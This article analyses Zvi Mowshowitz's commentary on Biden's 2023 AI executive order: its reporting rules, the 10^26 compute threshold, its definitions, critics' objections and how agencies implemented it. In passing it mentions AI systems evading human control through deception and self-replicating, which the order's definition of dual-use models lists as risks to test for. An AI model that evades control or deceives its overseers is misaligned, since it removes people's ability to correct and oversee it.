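# Zvi Mowshowitz on Biden's AI executive order, 2023–2025

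## What the order required and how Mowshowitz read it

Executive Order 14110 gave US federal agencies instructions on artificial intelligence. President Joe Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is 36 pages long and covers subjects from biological weapons to tenant screening. Some people who praised or attacked the order in the first days were reacting only to the White House fact sheet. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, spent Halloween reading the whole order and then published *On the Executive Order*, a close reading for people who did not want to read it themselves.

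Mowshowitz's newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, grew out of weekly posts on Covid. In *Bet on it*, an interview on the podcast Complex Systems, he recalled how weekly posts on AI replaced them and became his full-time work. Each week he covers the uses and harms of language models, new products and current debates. He also covers existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, which he takes very seriously. He considers himself a journalist and lets everyone read the newsletter for free.

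Mowshowitz wants less regulation on most subjects other than AI. He founded the think tank Balsa Research. According to the *Zvi Mowshowitz* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, Balsa has argued for more housing, looser environmental review and repeal of the Jones Act, a law that restricts shipping between American ports. In *Reactions to the Executive Order*, the companion to his close reading, he told the order's libertarian critics that he would gladly side with them on almost any other issue.

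### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. A president can issue one without a vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it the same way. A president can tell the Secretary of Commerce to write a guideline, but cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated or impose a duty on a private company without a law authorizing it. The order's definition of "agency" leaves out independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, so Biden could only encourage them to act.

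Most of the order addressed Biden's own departments and needed no special authority. To require reports from companies, however, he invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense, including the power to demand information from businesses. The rules on foreign customers of American cloud companies relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, as Biden explained in a letter to the Speaker of the House, which the White House published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

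Neil Chilson (2024), of the Abundance Institute, disputed this legal basis, testifying that the order imposed new burdens without authorization from Congress. Truth on the Market's *Biden's AI Executive Order Sees Dangers Around Every Virtual Corner* (2023) pointed out that the order does not specify how the government would police violations of the reporting requirements.

### The main parts

Section 4 contains the safety provisions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, had 270 days to produce guidelines for building AI safely. These had to cover red-team testing, in which people try to make a model behave dangerously to find its flaws before release. The Energy Department had to develop tools for judging whether a model could help someone create nuclear, chemical or biological threats.

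The same section gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing a "dual-use foundation model", the order's term for a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. These companies had to report their training plans and red-team results, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its outputs), and how they protected the weights. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

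The order used compute thresholds, amounts of computing power above which a rule applies, to determine who had to report until Commerce wrote a better rule. The main threshold for a model was a total of 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, over the whole of training. For a computing cluster, the threshold was a speed of 10^20 operations per second.

The rest of section 4 covered critical infrastructure such as power grids, the screening of synthetic DNA orders, and ways to label AI-generated content. It also set up a public consultation on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

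Section 5 covers immigration and competition, with steps to bring AI specialists to the United States, a pilot program to give researchers computing resources, and help for small firms. Section 6 required the Labor Department to publish principles for employers and report on support for displaced workers. Section 7 covers discrimination in criminal justice, public benefits, hiring and housing. Section 8 covers protections for consumers, patients, passengers and students, and section 9 covers privacy. Section 10 covers the federal government's own use of AI. It required each agency to name a chief AI officer, and the White House budget office to set minimum safeguards for uses that affect people's rights or safety. Section 11, on foreign policy, required the State and Commerce Departments to work with other countries on common standards.

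### Reports, and a few duties

Mowshowitz wrote that the order "mostly demands a lot of reports, almost entirely from within the government." Officials would write reports for other officials, who would then write more. He put the order's length at a little under 20,000 words, and *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, by Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani, gives a similar figure. The reports mattered to him because they showed which agencies might get jurisdiction over what, and because he thought they could lead to safety requirements for training and releasing large models, limits on foreign access to computing power, and compulsory watermarks on AI output.

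Others read the order in much the same way. AGORA's policy database entry, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, classifies it as applying primarily to government and not to the private sector. O'Reilly's *Preliminary Thoughts on the White House Executive Order on AI*, updated after a reading of the full text, concludes that the order would not affect the operation of current services such as ChatGPT. O'Reilly had hoped for a robust disclosure regime and was disappointed.

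The summary fits companies well but fits the government less well, because agencies had to do more than write reports. They had to appoint chief AI officers, and the Defense and Homeland Security Departments had to run a pilot project using AI to find and fix flaws in government software. A year later, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported more than one hundred completed actions.

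Mowshowitz also made mistakes in summarizing section 4.3, which covers critical infrastructure. He described it as a call for reports on cybersecurity, followed by an instruction to carry out their recommendations. The second half of the section is actually the pilot project, and he left out a provision in the first half. Once Homeland Security had worked NIST's risk framework into its guidelines for infrastructure owners, agencies had 240 days to take steps toward making all or part of those guidelines mandatory. Few provisions come closer to what critics feared, that voluntary guidance would turn into regulation.

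The binding duties he did find were all reporting duties. A developer had to report a large training run and its safety precautions, the owner of a large data center had to report it, and a company renting computing power to foreigners had to report on its customers, much as banks do. In each case, he stressed, the company could otherwise do what it wanted. The order's text supports him. Until NIST issued its testing guidance, a developer had to hand over the results of any tests it had conducted on dangers such as help with biological weapons, but section 4.2 did not require it to run any. The White House's fact sheet, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), went much further than the order, promising that these measures would ensure systems were safe before companies released them. It also left out the compute thresholds,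 which Mowshowitz considered the most important thing in the order.

Mowshowitz made the order's provisions on cloud customers sound stricter than they were. The order only told the Commerce Department to propose regulations, so cloud companies did not have to report anything when Biden signed it. The proposed reporting duty would cover only foreigners who train a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. Mowshowitz also described identity checks on "any foreigners" who want a cloud account, but section 4.2(d) concerns people who get their accounts through a foreign reseller.

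Mowshowitz called most of the other concrete actions trivial but made an exception for immigration. Officials had to shorten visa processing, recruit AI talent abroad and clarify the routes open to people of extraordinary ability. He conceded that this would speed up AI development, which he otherwise fears, but still thought it plainly right, and he complained that the government did not do it for every skilled field. The order's wording is softer than his enthusiasm suggests. Several provisions required the Secretary of State only to "consider" changing rules, and one that Mowshowitz read as adding AI skills to a list of shortage occupations only required the Labor Department to ask for public comment.

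His other exception was DNA synthesis, where he found the order's "closest thing to a restriction". Laboratories can buy made-to-order genetic material, and a malicious buyer might use it to build something dangerous. The order required the White House science office to write a framework for screening DNA orders and customers. Agencies that fund life-science research then had to require funding recipients to buy from suppliers that follow it. Mowshowitz called this clearly good and hoped that even people who want AI to advance as fast as possible would agree. But he was wrong to write that it would make sure everyone used the new procedures, because the requirement covered only federally funded research. A privately funded buyer could still go to a supplier that ignored the framework.

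Mowshowitz thought little of the rest of the order. He considered the privacy provisions "all talk" and those on workers mild and toothless. The competition provisions bothered him because, as he argued in *Reactions to the Executive Order*, antitrust law can forbid AI companies from agreeing to proceed safely instead of racing.

### The two definitions

Mowshowitz called the definition of "artificial intelligence" in section 3 the order's "big mistake". The section defines it as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting a real or virtual environment, in pursuit of "human-defined objectives". It adds that such systems perceive their environment, automatically turn what they perceive into models, and use the models to formulate options.

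He thought the definition was too narrow because it might exclude a system that generates its own objectives, since no human has defined them. Someone worried about loss of control would want to include exactly that kind of system. He also thought it was too wide because it might cover an automatic toilet flusher, which has an objective chosen by a human and makes a decision that affects a real environment. He also asked whether DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, would count as AI at all. He had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, draft an alternative, and judged it better than the official text. GPT-4's version allowed for objectives that a system derives for itself and excluded preprogrammed rules, simple statistics and ordinary databases, which addresses both problems.

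The flusher is the weaker of the two examples. It senses a person but doesn't build a model from what it senses, so it falls outside the definition if the further sentence is a requirement rather than a description. DALL-E seems to be covered, since the order separately defines generative AI as a class of AI models and lists images among its products. The definition is still broad. JD Supra's *President Biden Issues Executive Order*, a legal commentary, also concludes that the order reaches past tools like ChatGPT to machine-based systems that predict, recommend or decide. That breadth suits the sections on discrimination, where a simple scoring formula can do as much harm as a chatbot, but it suits the rest of the order less well.

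The loophole for systems with their own objectives had little practical effect on the reporting duty at first, because the interim rule covered "any model" above the compute threshold. It could have mattered more once Commerce replaced that rule. Biden's staff took the definition from federal law. Congress had enacted it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Mowshowitz quoted the legal citation but treated the definition as a free choice. It was only partly free, because a new definition would have left agencies working with one meaning of AI under the statute and another under the order.

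He was much happier with the definition of a dual-use foundation model. To qualify, a model must be trained on broad data, apply across a wide range of contexts and contain "at least tens of billions of parameters". It must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order's examples are making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Mowshowitz especially praised the wording on easy modification. It matters because users can often remove a model's safeguards, and the definition applies whether or not a developer has added any.

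His one substantive objection was to the minimum size of "tens of billions" of parameters. He would have called that size typical, not required, since he could imagine a model with 13 billion becoming dangerous enough to qualify before long. He also wondered, half joking, how many models with 19 billion parameters companies would now build. Both remarks assume a cutoff of 20 billion, which is his reading of "tens of billions" and doesn't appear in the order. The objection holds without that figure, because any fixed minimum excludes smaller models however dangerous they are. But here too the interim rule reduced the problem, since it went by computing power and set no minimum number of parameters.

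### What else he faulted

The order's use of the Defense Production Act exasperated Mowshowitz. He asked whether presidents could please stop invoking it, but made no legal argument. In *Reactions to the Executive Order*, he quoted a fuller objection from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who said that governments typically reserve the act for war or national emergencies and that using it here distorts AI "through the lens of security". Mowshowitz thought the reporting requirements themselves were eminently reasonable.

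He also regretted that the opening section does not mention existential risk, "only threats to national security". This is loosely put, as the section also lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and weakened competition. He is right that human extinction does not come up, though the order addresses something close to it later. Its definition of a dual-use foundation model includes evasion of human control, and developers had to report any test results on "self-replication or propagation". Mowshowitz's quotation from section 4.2 stops just before that line, but he did acknowledge, in discussing the testing provisions, that existential risks were implied.

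His last complaint concerned China. The White House fact sheet ends with a list of 20 countries and the European Union that the administration had consulted, and China is not on it. The CyberWire's *The US Executive Order and international cooperation on AI standards* also notes China's absence, along with Russia's. Mowshowitz guessed, without giving evidence, that nobody in Washington had called to ask. The order itself has no such list. In section 2(h), Biden committed the government to promoting AI safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors", but that commitment doesn't show whether anyone had called Beijing.

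### His verdict

Mowshowitz thought people's reactions to the order should depend on what they wanted. Those who want the government never to regulate AI, or to wait many years, and who do not worry about the most advanced models, should regret it. Those who want regulation within a few years, or who fear extinction from such models, should welcome it. He thought the compute thresholds should strengthen both reactions, since he saw them as the groundwork for any later controls. But the order contained so little immediate, substantive action that he thought anyone who had hoped for such action should regret the order, and anyone who had dreaded it should welcome the order.

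He granted that each side had a reasonable worry. Rules tend to grow stricter and seldom loosen, which he and others call the regulatory ratchet, and he wished people would fight it as hard in other fields as they did in AI. People on the other side might fear that the public would mistake reports for real action and that the order would crowd out something better. Because he feared advanced models himself, he welcomed the order, writing, "I am happy with the Executive Order."

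## The dispute over reporting rules and the 10^26 threshold

Many people whose posts Mowshowitz read that week were angry about the order. He collected their posts in *Reactions to the Executive Order* and answered them one at a time. In December 2023 he wrote about the order and the debates around it for Vox. People who worried about AI had mostly responded with cautious optimism. Opponents ranged from careful think-tank analysts to a startup founder who promised at least $100,000 toward lawsuits.

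### Do reports lead to controls?

Some critics thought the order already imposed controls. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *Attenuating Innovation (AI)* (2023), wrote that the order "goes far beyond setting up a commission or study". James Broughel, in Forbes, accused the government of regulating first and asking questions later. Mowshowitz replied that the order was the "Ask Questions First document" and asked which prescriptions Broughel meant. Mowshowitz was right about the text, at least as it applied to AI developers, who only had to tell the government what they were doing.

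The better critics granted this and argued about what the reports would become. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, expected agencies to gradually turn voluntary guidelines into a "back-door regulatory regime for AI" (R Street Institute, *Biden touts safety in AI order that gives feds more control*, 2023). He noted in *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage* (R Street Institute, 2023) that Congress was unlikely to pass a comprehensive AI law soon, and he thought its inaction would make this easier. He feared that many rules would together do the damage, a "death by a thousand cuts".

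Nabeel Qureshi, another critic, said that regulations usually start out reasonable and then only become less so. His example was institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects. Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, said sarcastically that a law that just calls for bureaucrats to prepare reports surely can't be a burden, and that no such law has ever grown into a huge waste of time that cripples important technologies. He didn't name a law, but the National Environmental Policy Act fits. As written, it mainly requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it, but the studies can take years. Mowshowitz would find this example hard to dismiss, since his own think tank campaigns for looser environmental review.

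One of his readers on the forum LessWrong explained how a harmless-looking order could make later rules easier to pass. A new fire-safety standard for restaurants is easy to pass when the law already has a concept of a restaurant and officials already track them. The order similarly brought "model weights", "dual-use foundation model" and thresholds of computing power into official language. It did little with these terms, but the next rule could use them without explaining them.

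A commenter on Mowshowitz's post argued that if regulation grows this way, opponents should ignore the fact that these were only reports and start a huge political fight at once. The commenter pointed out that people who fear extinction from AI also object before dangerous capabilities appear. Mowshowitz had written that needless burdens might pile up but that he didn't expect them to, and another commenter replied that this was "a guarantee."

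Mowshowitz agreed with much of this. He called slippery-slope arguments usually valid and said they were the correct reason to worry about this order. But he complained that the critics offered no alternative except to do nothing indefinitely, and that people who object to every proposal in the same words tell us nothing about this one. He also admitted that he wanted what they feared, writing that "the ability to interfere with AI capabilities is the point." He thought the government would eventually have to impose costly safety requirements on the most capable models or prohibit them.

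This admission matters more than the rest of his reply, because he can't reassure opponents of AI limits by saying the order only requires reports if he hopes those reports will lead to limits. The two sides largely agreed about where the order might lead, but disagreed about how dangerous advanced AI is. Someone who expects it to kill everyone will accept a lot of pointless paperwork for a chance to prevent that, but someone who doesn't will see no benefit that justifies the paperwork.

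The charge that critics wanted to do nothing was not fair to all of them. Andrew Ng, for example, wanted rules on how people use AI. The charge fits Thierer fairly well, because he later asked a House subcommittee for a national framework modeled on the one Congress created for the internet in the 1990s, which mostly left companies alone.

Another weakness in the comparison is that environmental review can stop construction. An agency cannot approve a project until it finishes its study, and opponents can sue over gaps in it. Under Biden's order, a company could keep training while it filed its reports, and outsiders gained no right to sue. The reports would have resembled environmental review only if the government had made developers wait for permission, which Mowshowitz hoped it would do for models capable enough to be dangerous.

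International Policy Digest was more hopeful about where reports lead, arguing that officials who understand a field write narrower rules for it. Its example was critical infrastructure, where nine federal agencies had assessed the risks and regulation for systems such as the electricity grid was on the way. The example supports the critics' claim that reports lead to rules, so International Policy Digest disagreed with them only about whether the rules would be bad.

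The question remains unsettled, as Trump revoked the order before anyone could see how well its reporting rules would work over time. His June 2026 AI order states that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing, but *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) argues that the same section lays the groundwork for a mandatory system.

### Should rules cover models or their uses?

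Ng thought the order should have regulated uses of AI that can hurt people rather than foundation models, which are general tools. *White House Moves to Regulate AI* (2023), from the newsletter of his company DeepLearning.AI, lists underwriting tools, healthcare devices and autonomous vehicles as suitable targets for regulation. It praises much of the order but argues that reporting requirements for basic technology slow innovation.

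Ng also objected to using computing power as the trigger for reporting, saying, "Today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch." He argued that as chips improved, small companies without compliance departments would cross a threshold meant for very large ones.

Jim Fan, a researcher at the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with Ng and gave an example. Someone could download an object detector, train a classifier to guess people's ethnicity, and mount a gun on a robot dog. The software would need fewer than 100 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a chatbot's, so no compute threshold would catch it. Fan (2023) wanted strict requirements, even audits, for uses such as healthcare and self-driving cars. In *First take on the White House Executive Order on AI* (2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus relayed a related complaint from the engineer Missy Cummings that the order's reporting duty applied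 to foundation models, which probably few driverless cars had used until recently.

Mowshowitz gave two reasons for regulating the training of models rather than their uses. First, he argued that a sufficiently capable model is dangerous whatever its developer intends, because once anyone can download it, people will do everything it can be modified to do, even if some uses are forbidden. Second, he argued that policing uses would require the government to check every command given to every sufficiently general model, while policing training only requires it to watch large concentrations of computing power. He therefore thought that regulating uses, which critics who called the order intrusive were asking for, would be far more intrusive.

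His second answer holds for criminal misuse but is weak against what Ng actually proposed. A regulator can approve a medical device or an underwriting tool before a company sells it, without reading anyone's prompts. But Ng's approach offers little against someone who uses a downloaded model to design a pathogen, because that person has no product to submit for approval. The economist Samuel Hammond similarly argued that regulators can't write rules for particular uses of a highly general system when nobody can predict what it will be able to do. GovAI's *Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) also argues for governing how companies develop and release such models, and observes that an apartment building gets more public oversight than a frontier model.

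Mowshowitz did not respond directly to the robot dog example. The example shows that small systems can be deadly, which is a reason to have other rules as well. The order had many of them, and he pointed out that most of its later sections are about particular applications and harms.

Narayanan and colleagues, who advocate openness, judged the order good news for openness on balance. Advocates like them would probably have been the most alarmed if it had threatened open models. Of the six groups of policies they thought might affect openness, the order left out the one they disliked most, which would license developers or make them liable for what others do with their models. Every open model up to then was well below the threshold, and the public consultation on open models left the question of further rules undecided.

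They did have doubts about regulating models, because once a large model is released, anyone can cheaply fine-tune it (train it a little further) and get very different behavior without having to register the result. They doubted that any fixed criterion could predict how risky a model would be, though they thought the reports taken together might help the government understand the risks. They also warned that the registry could lead to licensing. As training gets cheaper, they argued, enforcing licenses would take "increasingly draconian global surveillance". Each side accused the other of needing a surveillance state, and both had a point, because monitoring is easy only while dangerous models require large data centers.

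Narayanan and colleagues preferred to protect the likely targets of attack, for example by screening DNA orders and fixing vulnerable software. Mowshowitz welcomed that as an addition but could not see how things would end well if malicious people had unrestricted access to the best models. He thought a developer's safety tests should also cover versions of the model fine-tuned with up to about 1 percent of the computing power used to train it. If no open model above some level could pass such a test, he was content to have no open models above that level.

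Several opponents saw the order as a favor to large companies. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, called it a clear case of regulatory capture in Hardcore Software's *211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* (2023). It is hard to see how the order would have favored large companies, since the reporting duty fell on the largest developers and left their smaller rivals alone. In *Agustin Lebron on the new AI Executive Order (from my email)*, the trader Agustin Lebron (2023) expected it to embolden OpenAI's competitors, who could build anything up to the threshold on more equal terms. Bindu Reddy, the chief executive of Abacus.AI and a harsh critic of the order, conceded that if anything it wasn't good for OpenAI, and Mowshowitz pointed this out to his readers.

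### Was the line in the right place?

The order contained three interim figures:

| What it covered | Threshold | Kind of quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 operations in training | Total |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training | Total |
| A computing cluster in one data center, with fast internal networking | 10^20 operations per second at its theoretical maximum | Speed |

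A cluster exactly at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would need about 11.6 days to reach the 10^26 operations set for a general model. Real training runs fall short of a machine's theoretical maximum, and at 40 percent of it the same run would take about 29 days. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3.14 × 10^23 operations to train, which the cluster could in theory perform in 52 minutes.

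Engineers estimate the operations needed to train a language model by multiplying its parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, and then by six. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, like the largest version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2, needs 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations. The 10^26 threshold was about 119 times higher. Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of the AI software PyTorch, correctly wrote that regulation started at roughly 100 times the operations such a model needs, but he put the model's total at about 5 × 10^24, which is six times too high.

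A critic whom Mowshowitz quoted as Varun made a bigger mistake, describing the threshold as "10^26 floating-point operations (or 0.1 exaflops)". "Exa" means 10^18, so 0.1 exa-operations is 10^17, which is a billion times too small, as a commenter on Mowshowitz's post pointed out. The unit is also wrong, because engineers normally use "exaflops" for speed. A machine running at 0.1 exaflops performs 10^17 operations per second and would need almost 32 years to reach 10^26. Varun's error made a threshold for the world's largest training runs sound like one an ordinary company might cross by accident.

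The lower threshold for biology, 10^23 operations, also confused people. It applied to models trained primarily on biological sequences and counted both integer and floating-point operations, but David Vorick, one of the first to post about it, took it for a separate limit on integer arithmetic. A model the size of GPT-3 would have exceeded it if most of its training data had been DNA. Katie Link, who worked on healthcare at the AI company Hugging Face, worried about how the order's biological provisions would affect research and open science. Mowshowitz didn't expect registration to matter much, and asked what harm it would do if Google had to register its next protein model.

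Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing and AI policy, estimated that the cluster threshold meant roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or half that under a more generous way of counting operations. He knew of no public information about a cluster that large. The chip count depends on the precision of the calculations. Suhail, the founder who had offered money for lawsuits, also got 50,000 chips for 16-bit calculations, but 1.5 million for slower 32-bit ones. The order did not specify a precision, though its phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests the smaller count.

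Mowshowitz had argued for a threshold of about 10^26 before the order came out. He thought a lower one would have seemed unreasonable and provoked more opposition, and a higher one would have had too little effect. He accepted a real risk that it was too high.

A commenter on LessWrong thought the 10^26 threshold was far too high, arguing that the government needed to know what companies were doing and that reporting placed very little burden on them. If companies that admitted their technology might cause extinction complained about reporting to the government, the commenter said, the public would take the government's side. Mowshowitz replied that the reaction would have been quite bad if the order had immediately affected anyone but the major labs. He thought a much lower threshold would have been a strategic error and that it would have been hard to persuade the Biden administration to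 accept it, though he said he might be wrong.

The commenter had the stronger argument about cost. Mowshowitz repeatedly told the order's opponents that the cost of a report was trivial next to that of a large training run, and that would have been nearly as true at 10^25. But the commenter also claimed that very few companies trained models above 10^20 operations, which is about 3,000 times less than GPT-3 had used. By Heim's figures, a single H100 could perform that many in about 14 hours. A threshold near 10^20 would have covered students and hobbyists, and the critics' warnings about the government regulating everyone's computers would have come true. Mowshowitz's political argument is harder to judge. Opponents were furious at a threshold that probably no existing model had crossed. A lower one might have made them angrier, or they might have been just as furious at any number.

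Mowshowitz thought that GPT-4 had some chance of being above the threshold and that next-generation models plausibly would be. The first model to come close was Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023. Mowshowitz noted an estimate, with wide error bars, that it had taken 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. "Again, what a coincidence," he wrote. It probably was a coincidence, since Google announced the model about five weeks after Biden signed the order and must have planned such a large training run well before the signing.

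Some later models crossed the threshold, and the research group Epoch AI keeps a list of those it estimates to be above 10^26. But a developer could come close to the best models without crossing it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that nearly matched the leading American models. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3, uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 training operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold.

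Mowshowitz correctly predicted that models would cross the 10^26 threshold, but if he meant the next generation as a whole, he was wrong. Ng had expected progress to push small companies over the threshold, but R1's developer came close to the leaders while staying far below it.

The reason is efficiency. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability about sixfold each year. If that rate held from the signing of the order, the requirement would fall 216-fold in three years. By late 2026, a developer could then match a 2023 model trained with 10^26 operations using about 4.6 × 10^23, fewer than the 70-billion-parameter model in the example above needed. Lebron had predicted that the order would spur research into getting more from less data. Narayanan and colleagues explained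 the trend better in advance, arguing that developers save so much money through efficiency that a reporting duty could hardly add to the incentive.

Mowshowitz warned in *Reactions to the Executive Order* that 10^26 operations would produce more and more intelligence over time, and that the government might have to lower the threshold instead of raising it. The evidence supports him, but it also supports a fear raised by the investor Paul Graham in a post that Reason reprinted. Graham thought the government was heading toward regulating private individuals' computing "at an exponential rate". To track a fixed level of ability, officials would have to divide the threshold by six every year, and it would soon be low enough to cover computers that ordinary people own. Mowshowitz did not deny this. He said he would love to hear of an alternative that worked, and that without one people could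 only argue over how far the regulation should go.

Mowshowitz's most alarming claim in the close reading was that any model above the 10^26 threshold that was also "a move up from previous models" would pose substantial existential risk. R1 weakens the reasoning behind this claim. The danger he feared comes from what a model can do, and if a developer can come close to the frontier with a thirtieth of 10^26 operations, the size of the training run is a poor guide to a model's capabilities. A government relying on the threshold alone would not learn of an American model trained the same way. R1 does not refute the claim, which covers only models above the threshold. The absence of a catastrophe so far does not refute it either, since a substantial risk can fail to come true.

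## How the agencies and the AI Safety Institute carried out the order

The White House said federal agencies met the order's deadlines throughout 2024. The permanent rule that would have required AI companies to report to the government was still a proposal when Trump revoked the order. The most durable result was the US AI Safety Institute, a small testing body that the order never mentions.

### The deadlines

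The first large batch of work, the 90-day actions, was due on 28 January 2024. The next day, the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2024) that agencies had completed all of them. The National Science Foundation had launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power and data from 11 federal agencies and more than 25 outside partners. The Commerce Department had proposed its rule on foreign customers of cloud companies, but never finalized it under Biden.

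Outside checks on these claims were limited. *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024), an assessment by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), found swift progress and more openness 90 days after the order. But HAI last updated its public tracker of the order's requirements in June 2024, so it did not check the White House's claims about the second half of the year.

The strictest rules to come out of the order were issued 150 days after it was signed and applied only to the government. Under a budget office policy that the White House announced in a March *Fact Sheet* (2024), agencies had until 1 December 2024 to put safeguards around any AI use that affected people's rights or safety. An agency that couldn't do so generally had to stop using the system.

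The White House again reported everything done on time in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024), 180 days after the order. Its science office had by then published the framework for screening DNA orders, which Mowshowitz had considered the closest thing in the order to a restriction. Federally funded buyers did not have to follow the framework until April 2025, and Trump revoked the order three months before that.

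Agencies published most of the technical guidance for the 270-day deadline. The White House reported in its July *Fact Sheet* (2024) that they had again finished on schedule. NIST's guide to generative AI lists 12 risks and just over 200 actions that developers can take against them. The AI Safety Institute published draft guidance on preventing the misuse of dual-use foundation models. The institute advised developers to estimate a model's dangerous abilities before building it, protect the weights from theft, and release the model only once they had the risk under control. This guidance was still in its second draft when Biden left office.

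All of this guidance was voluntary. In Brookings' *Will the White House AI Executive Order deliver on its promises?* (2023), a collection of responses from its scholars, Mark MacCarthy had complained that the order relied on optional standards almost everywhere outside national security. He gave the example of watermarking standards, which would apply to agencies but which companies could ignore. His criticism held up well. Mowshowitz had hoped that NIST's work would eventually turn into safety requirements for large models, but it remained advice under Biden.

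The Commerce Department's consultation on open-weight models also ended without restrictions. The department asked for comments in February 2024 and published its report in July. The report found too little evidence either to justify limits on releasing weights or to rule them out later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with set warning signs, and be ready to act.

Mowshowitz had criticized this kind of reasoning in *AI #55* (March 2024), while the consultation was still open, when he discussed the plan of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to release the weights of its model Grok. He expected no particular harm from Grok itself, but objected that too many people asked only whether a model was dangerous now, when the release made xAI more likely to release later, more dangerous models too. The Commerce report's recommendation to watch for new dangers partly addresses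 this objection. But nobody can recall weights after people have downloaded them, so watching for dangers works only if officials see the danger before the release.

Another Brookings scholar, Cameron Kerry, had warned that the order's many tasks would strain agencies' ability to master AI, and called the planned hiring drive an early test. The White House said the government had made more than 200 AI hires by July 2024. That was a gain, but a small one for a program that involved almost every federal department.

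### What became of the reporting duty

In January 2024 the White House said it had used the Defense Production Act to "compel" developers of the most powerful systems to report to the Commerce Department, and that these companies "now must share" vital information, especially safety test results. The law firm Mintz (2024) listed this step among the most important of the order's first 90 days. The White House did not name any company that had filed a report or say how many had.

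Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, conducted a pilot survey of developers in early 2024. The government therefore probably received some information that year, but how much, and from whom, is not public.

In September 2024 the bureau proposed a permanent rule. An American company would have had to notify the bureau in any quarter in which it trained a model above the order's main threshold or planned to within six months. The same requirement would have applied to large computing clusters, though the bureau raised the networking speed that defined them from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The bureau would then have sent the company questions on the subjects listed in the order, with 30 days to answer. It expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

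The comment period closed in October 2024. Commerce had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order, so the quarterly reports never began.

The figure of 15 companies supports Mowshowitz's view that the duty would fall on very few firms. John Villasenor raised two other objections in the Brookings collection, which the small number of companies does not resolve. He thought the order stretched the Defense Production Act well past its purpose. He also pointed out that a government list of who held the best models, how they guarded them and where their computers were would show foreign spies what to target. The list would have been just as attractive to steal if it covered only the few most important companies.

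### A new institute at NIST

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute at the start of November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, and placed it inside NIST. The institute was meant to support the responsibilities that the order gave to the Commerce Department, according to a passage quoted in the forum thread *NIST staffers revolt against expected appointment*. The department itself created the institute, so revoking the order did not abolish it, as Fortune (2025) noted. The institute had no protection in law, however, because none of the bills introduced in Congress in 2024 to establish it by statute passed.

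The Washington Times (2024) described the institute's job as giving technical guidance to regulators when the administration named Elizabeth Kelly to run it that February. The institute was never a regulator itself. Kelly had worked on financial regulation and technology policy at the White House, and a senior official there called her a "driving force" behind the order.

Money was short from the start. In March 2024 Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer announced up to $10 million for the institute, while Britain had started its own institute with £100 million. Biden's next budget request included $65 million for Commerce to carry out the order, about $50 million of it for the institute, according to an analyst's breakdown in *AI #55*. Mowshowitz introduced this as the White House asking for money "so it can actually do the things" in the order. Congress never passed that budget and kept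 most agencies near their existing funding.

### The dispute over Paul Christiano

The choice of Paul Christiano as technical leader caused a bigger fight than the budget. At OpenAI, he had pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. According to NIST (2024), he later founded the Alignment Research Center and started a program there to test advanced models for dangerous abilities, and that program became a separate organization, METR.

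In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported, citing at least two anonymous sources, that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign if the researcher got the job. The staff objected to his ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long supported work on AI risk. They feared for the institute's objectivity, and one said NIST had rushed his hiring. On the forum thread about the report, one commenter doubted that the sources worked at NIST, while another replied that a threat to resign was concrete enough to take seriously.

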